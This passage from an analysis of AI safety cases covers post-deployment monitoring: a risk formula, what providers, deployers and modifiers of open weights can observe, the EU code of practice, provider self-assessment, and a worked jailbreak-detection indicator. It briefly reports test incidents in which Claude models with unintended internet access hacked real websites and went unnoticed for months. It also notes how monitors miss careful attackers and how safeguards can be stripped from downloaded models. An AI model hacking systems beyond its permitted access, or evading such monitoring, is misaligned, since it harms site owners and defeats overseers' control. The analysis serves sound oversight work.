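For this claim, a safety case needs an estimate of harm to compare with the limit. Clymer and colleagues estimate the yearly risk from one kind of attack as

$$R = a \, D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

Here $a$ is the expected number of attempts a year, $D$ is the average damage from a successful one, $f(t)$ describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. Safeguards reduce $p(t)$ because attackers lose time getting past them. The risk due to the assistant is $R$ with the assistant minus $R$ without it.

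Usage data can test the assumed number of attempts. Suppose experts expect 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success and average damage of $100 billion if it succeeds. The expected damage is then $2 billion a year. Confirming 60 attempts in a year would triple the estimate to $6 billion if the other numbers are right, or raise it by less if bans stopped some of the attempts. Finding only five wouldn't justify lowering the assumption to five, because investigators may have missed some.

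Even counting attempts requires more than anonymous clusters. Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. An investigator would therefore have to follow an account over time, which could be done in a safety run but not in a research run.

The records contain almost no information about $D$ and little about whether someone who got useful answers could have carried out the rest of the plan. Clymer and colleagues call their version "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Usage data can show that such an estimate is too low, but they cannot establish that total harm is below $T$. The formula also leaves out harms that build up gradually, such as emotional dependence.

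### What the provider, the deployer and the modifier can see

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on a provider's model, and the provider wants to argue that the model seldom gives dangerous advice about doses. The provider can look for wrong doses across thousands of products, where its contracts let it keep and study the conversations. If an update introduces the same error into many products, only the provider can notice the pattern. But it may not know whether a user is a pharmacist checking a label or the parent of a sick child, and it will rarely learn whether anyone took the drug.

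The pharmacy knows who its customers are and what the assistant is for. Its pharmacists can check a sample of answers, and it may hear when something goes wrong. But with only a few thousand conversations a week, it might find one serious error and have no way to tell whether the same error is happening elsewhere.

The two companies' evidence would be much more useful if combined in one argument. The pharmacists' checks would show how often the provider's classifier is wrong about doses, and customers' complaints would give at least a rough idea of how often bad advice leads to harm. The provider could use both to correct its count across other products, though a classifier that works well on conversations with a pharmacy's customers may do worse on those with a fitness app's.

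Someone who downloads a model's weights can remove its tendency to refuse, retrain it on medical texts and run it on their own computers, and may not report to anyone. The original provider will receive none of the conversations and cannot fix or withdraw the copies. A safety case for a downloadable model therefore has to depend mostly on tests before release, including tests of versions with the safeguards removed. Cooperative modifiers could add their own test results and incident reports. A single well-documented case of harm could disprove a claim that modified copies are safe, but a lack of reports is hardly evidence for that claim.

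### Monitoring under the EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* builds some of this into regulation. It is part of a voluntary code that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Providers that sign it agree to write a report for each model that justifies accepting the model's risks and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold".

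Signatories then monitor the model after release to check whether the risks are still acceptable. The suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving logging of the model's inputs and outputs. Signatories must consider these examples, but they do not have to build a system like Clio.

If one of the listed conditions occurs, or people's use of the model changes materially, the provider must update its report within a "reasonable amount of time". An unforeseen cluster could therefore have legal consequences if it showed that people were using a model in a materially different way. The provider must also generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

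The code also covers some of what the provider cannot see. Signatories agree to tell deployers, modifiers and users how to report serious incidents to the provider or to the authorities. A provider must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. Later reports must include any related patterns from monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses. These channels will help if a pharmacy wants to report a problem, but they won't reveal a modifier who prefers to stay unknown.

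Each signatory chooses its own conditions and most of its own measurements. The monitoring terms give independent evaluators access to the model but not to usage records, so an evaluator could test the model's answers about doses but could not check how often people ask for them.

### A provider measuring itself

The argument for relying on providers is that only they can see across all the products built on a model. An outside body could not have screened 133 million contractor exchanges without Anthropic's help. Anthropic also chose to publish the failure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with revealing much that it did not have to.

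Even so, a provider has an interest in the answer. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public material, METR concluded that the February section did not adequately support its finding of very low risk, but did not conclude that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) describes its risk reports as subject to review by independent external parties. But according to Mowshowitz, the trust that can request an outside review of the August edition had not done so. Anthropic did have a Claude model review the draft. The resulting review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

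A provider also might not notice a failure quickly. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude models had unintended access to the real internet, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar (2026) objected that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These were test runs, not customers' conversations, but Anthropic had full access to the transcripts.

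A safety argument that depends on a fast response can fail if detection is slow. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk exceeds the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears. The developer's one-month response period starts only when it notices the jailbreak, so it has about two months to notice it. By comparison, the contractor gap lasted eleven months. The simulation's numbers are only illustrative, and a public jailbreak would reach many more people than a gap on contractor platforms. But a provider that promises to respond within a month should also show how long it usually takes to notice a problem.

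A provider has little reason to invent evidence against itself, so such evidence deserves more trust than evidence in its favour. Anthropic's finding that its classifiers were off is therefore more convincing than its finding that nobody took advantage of this.

### A worked indicator

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that safety cases for AI alignment rarely serve as a tool for managing risk throughout a system's life. One remedy is a live indicator, a measurement that the provider repeats and compares with a limit set in advance. Clymer and colleagues propose a continuous signal from red-teamers who keep attacking the safeguards after release. A count from real traffic could supplement it, as in this invented example:

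| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model gives serious help with a prohibited biological request in fewer than 2 of every million conversations |
| Metric | Confirmed cases each week among 10 million conversations, chosen at random from all products and contractor platforms |
| Error rates | The classifier catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 other conversations |
| Trigger level | Ten confirmed cases in a week, or less than 99.9% of traffic passing through the blocking classifiers |
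| Response | Investigators look for a shared jailbreak within a day; the provider fixes the problem within a month or restricts access, and revises the safety case |
| Outside check | An auditor tests the classifier on its own set of transcripts and sends marked test messages through every product |

Suppose the true rate is normally 0.5 per million. The weekly sample then contains about five cases, and reviewers confirm about four. The confirmed count would reach ten by chance about once every two and a half years. If the true rate rose to 2 per million, the sample would contain about 20 cases, reviewers would confirm about 16, and the confirmed count would reach ten in about 96% of weeks.

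The indicator is much less reliable if the classifier's sensitivity is lower than assumed. If the classifier caught only 40% of cases, reviewers would confirm about eight a week at the same true rate, and the count would reach ten in only 28% of weeks. The auditor therefore needs its own transcripts to test the classifier. If the classifier flagged 160 out of 200, its sensitivity on that kind of material would probably be between 74% and 85%. The marked messages would show whether any product was bypassing the safeguards, without giving the auditor access to users' conversations.

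Checking 10 million conversations a week would cost about $4,500 at the 2024 price of extracting one Clio facet. Reviewers would also intrude on users' privacy by reading about 100 wrongly flagged conversations every week. A second automated filter could reduce that number, but it might also discard true cases. Mowshowitz describes such a filter in Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use of Claude. It cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it lost most of the true positives.

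Anthropic gave similar monitoring less priority because it did not find the results actionable enough. A fixed trigger and response would partly solve that problem, and a provider that has signed the EU code could list the trigger among the conditions that would undermine its safety case. Staff might still lose interest if the count stayed near zero for a year, but the auditor's tests would at least show whether the monitor still worked.

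The indicator is designed to catch a jailbreak that spreads and would probably miss one careful attacker. If the provider handled 500 million conversations a week, the sample would contain 2% of them, so someone who got past the safeguards in 50 conversations would add only about one case to the count.
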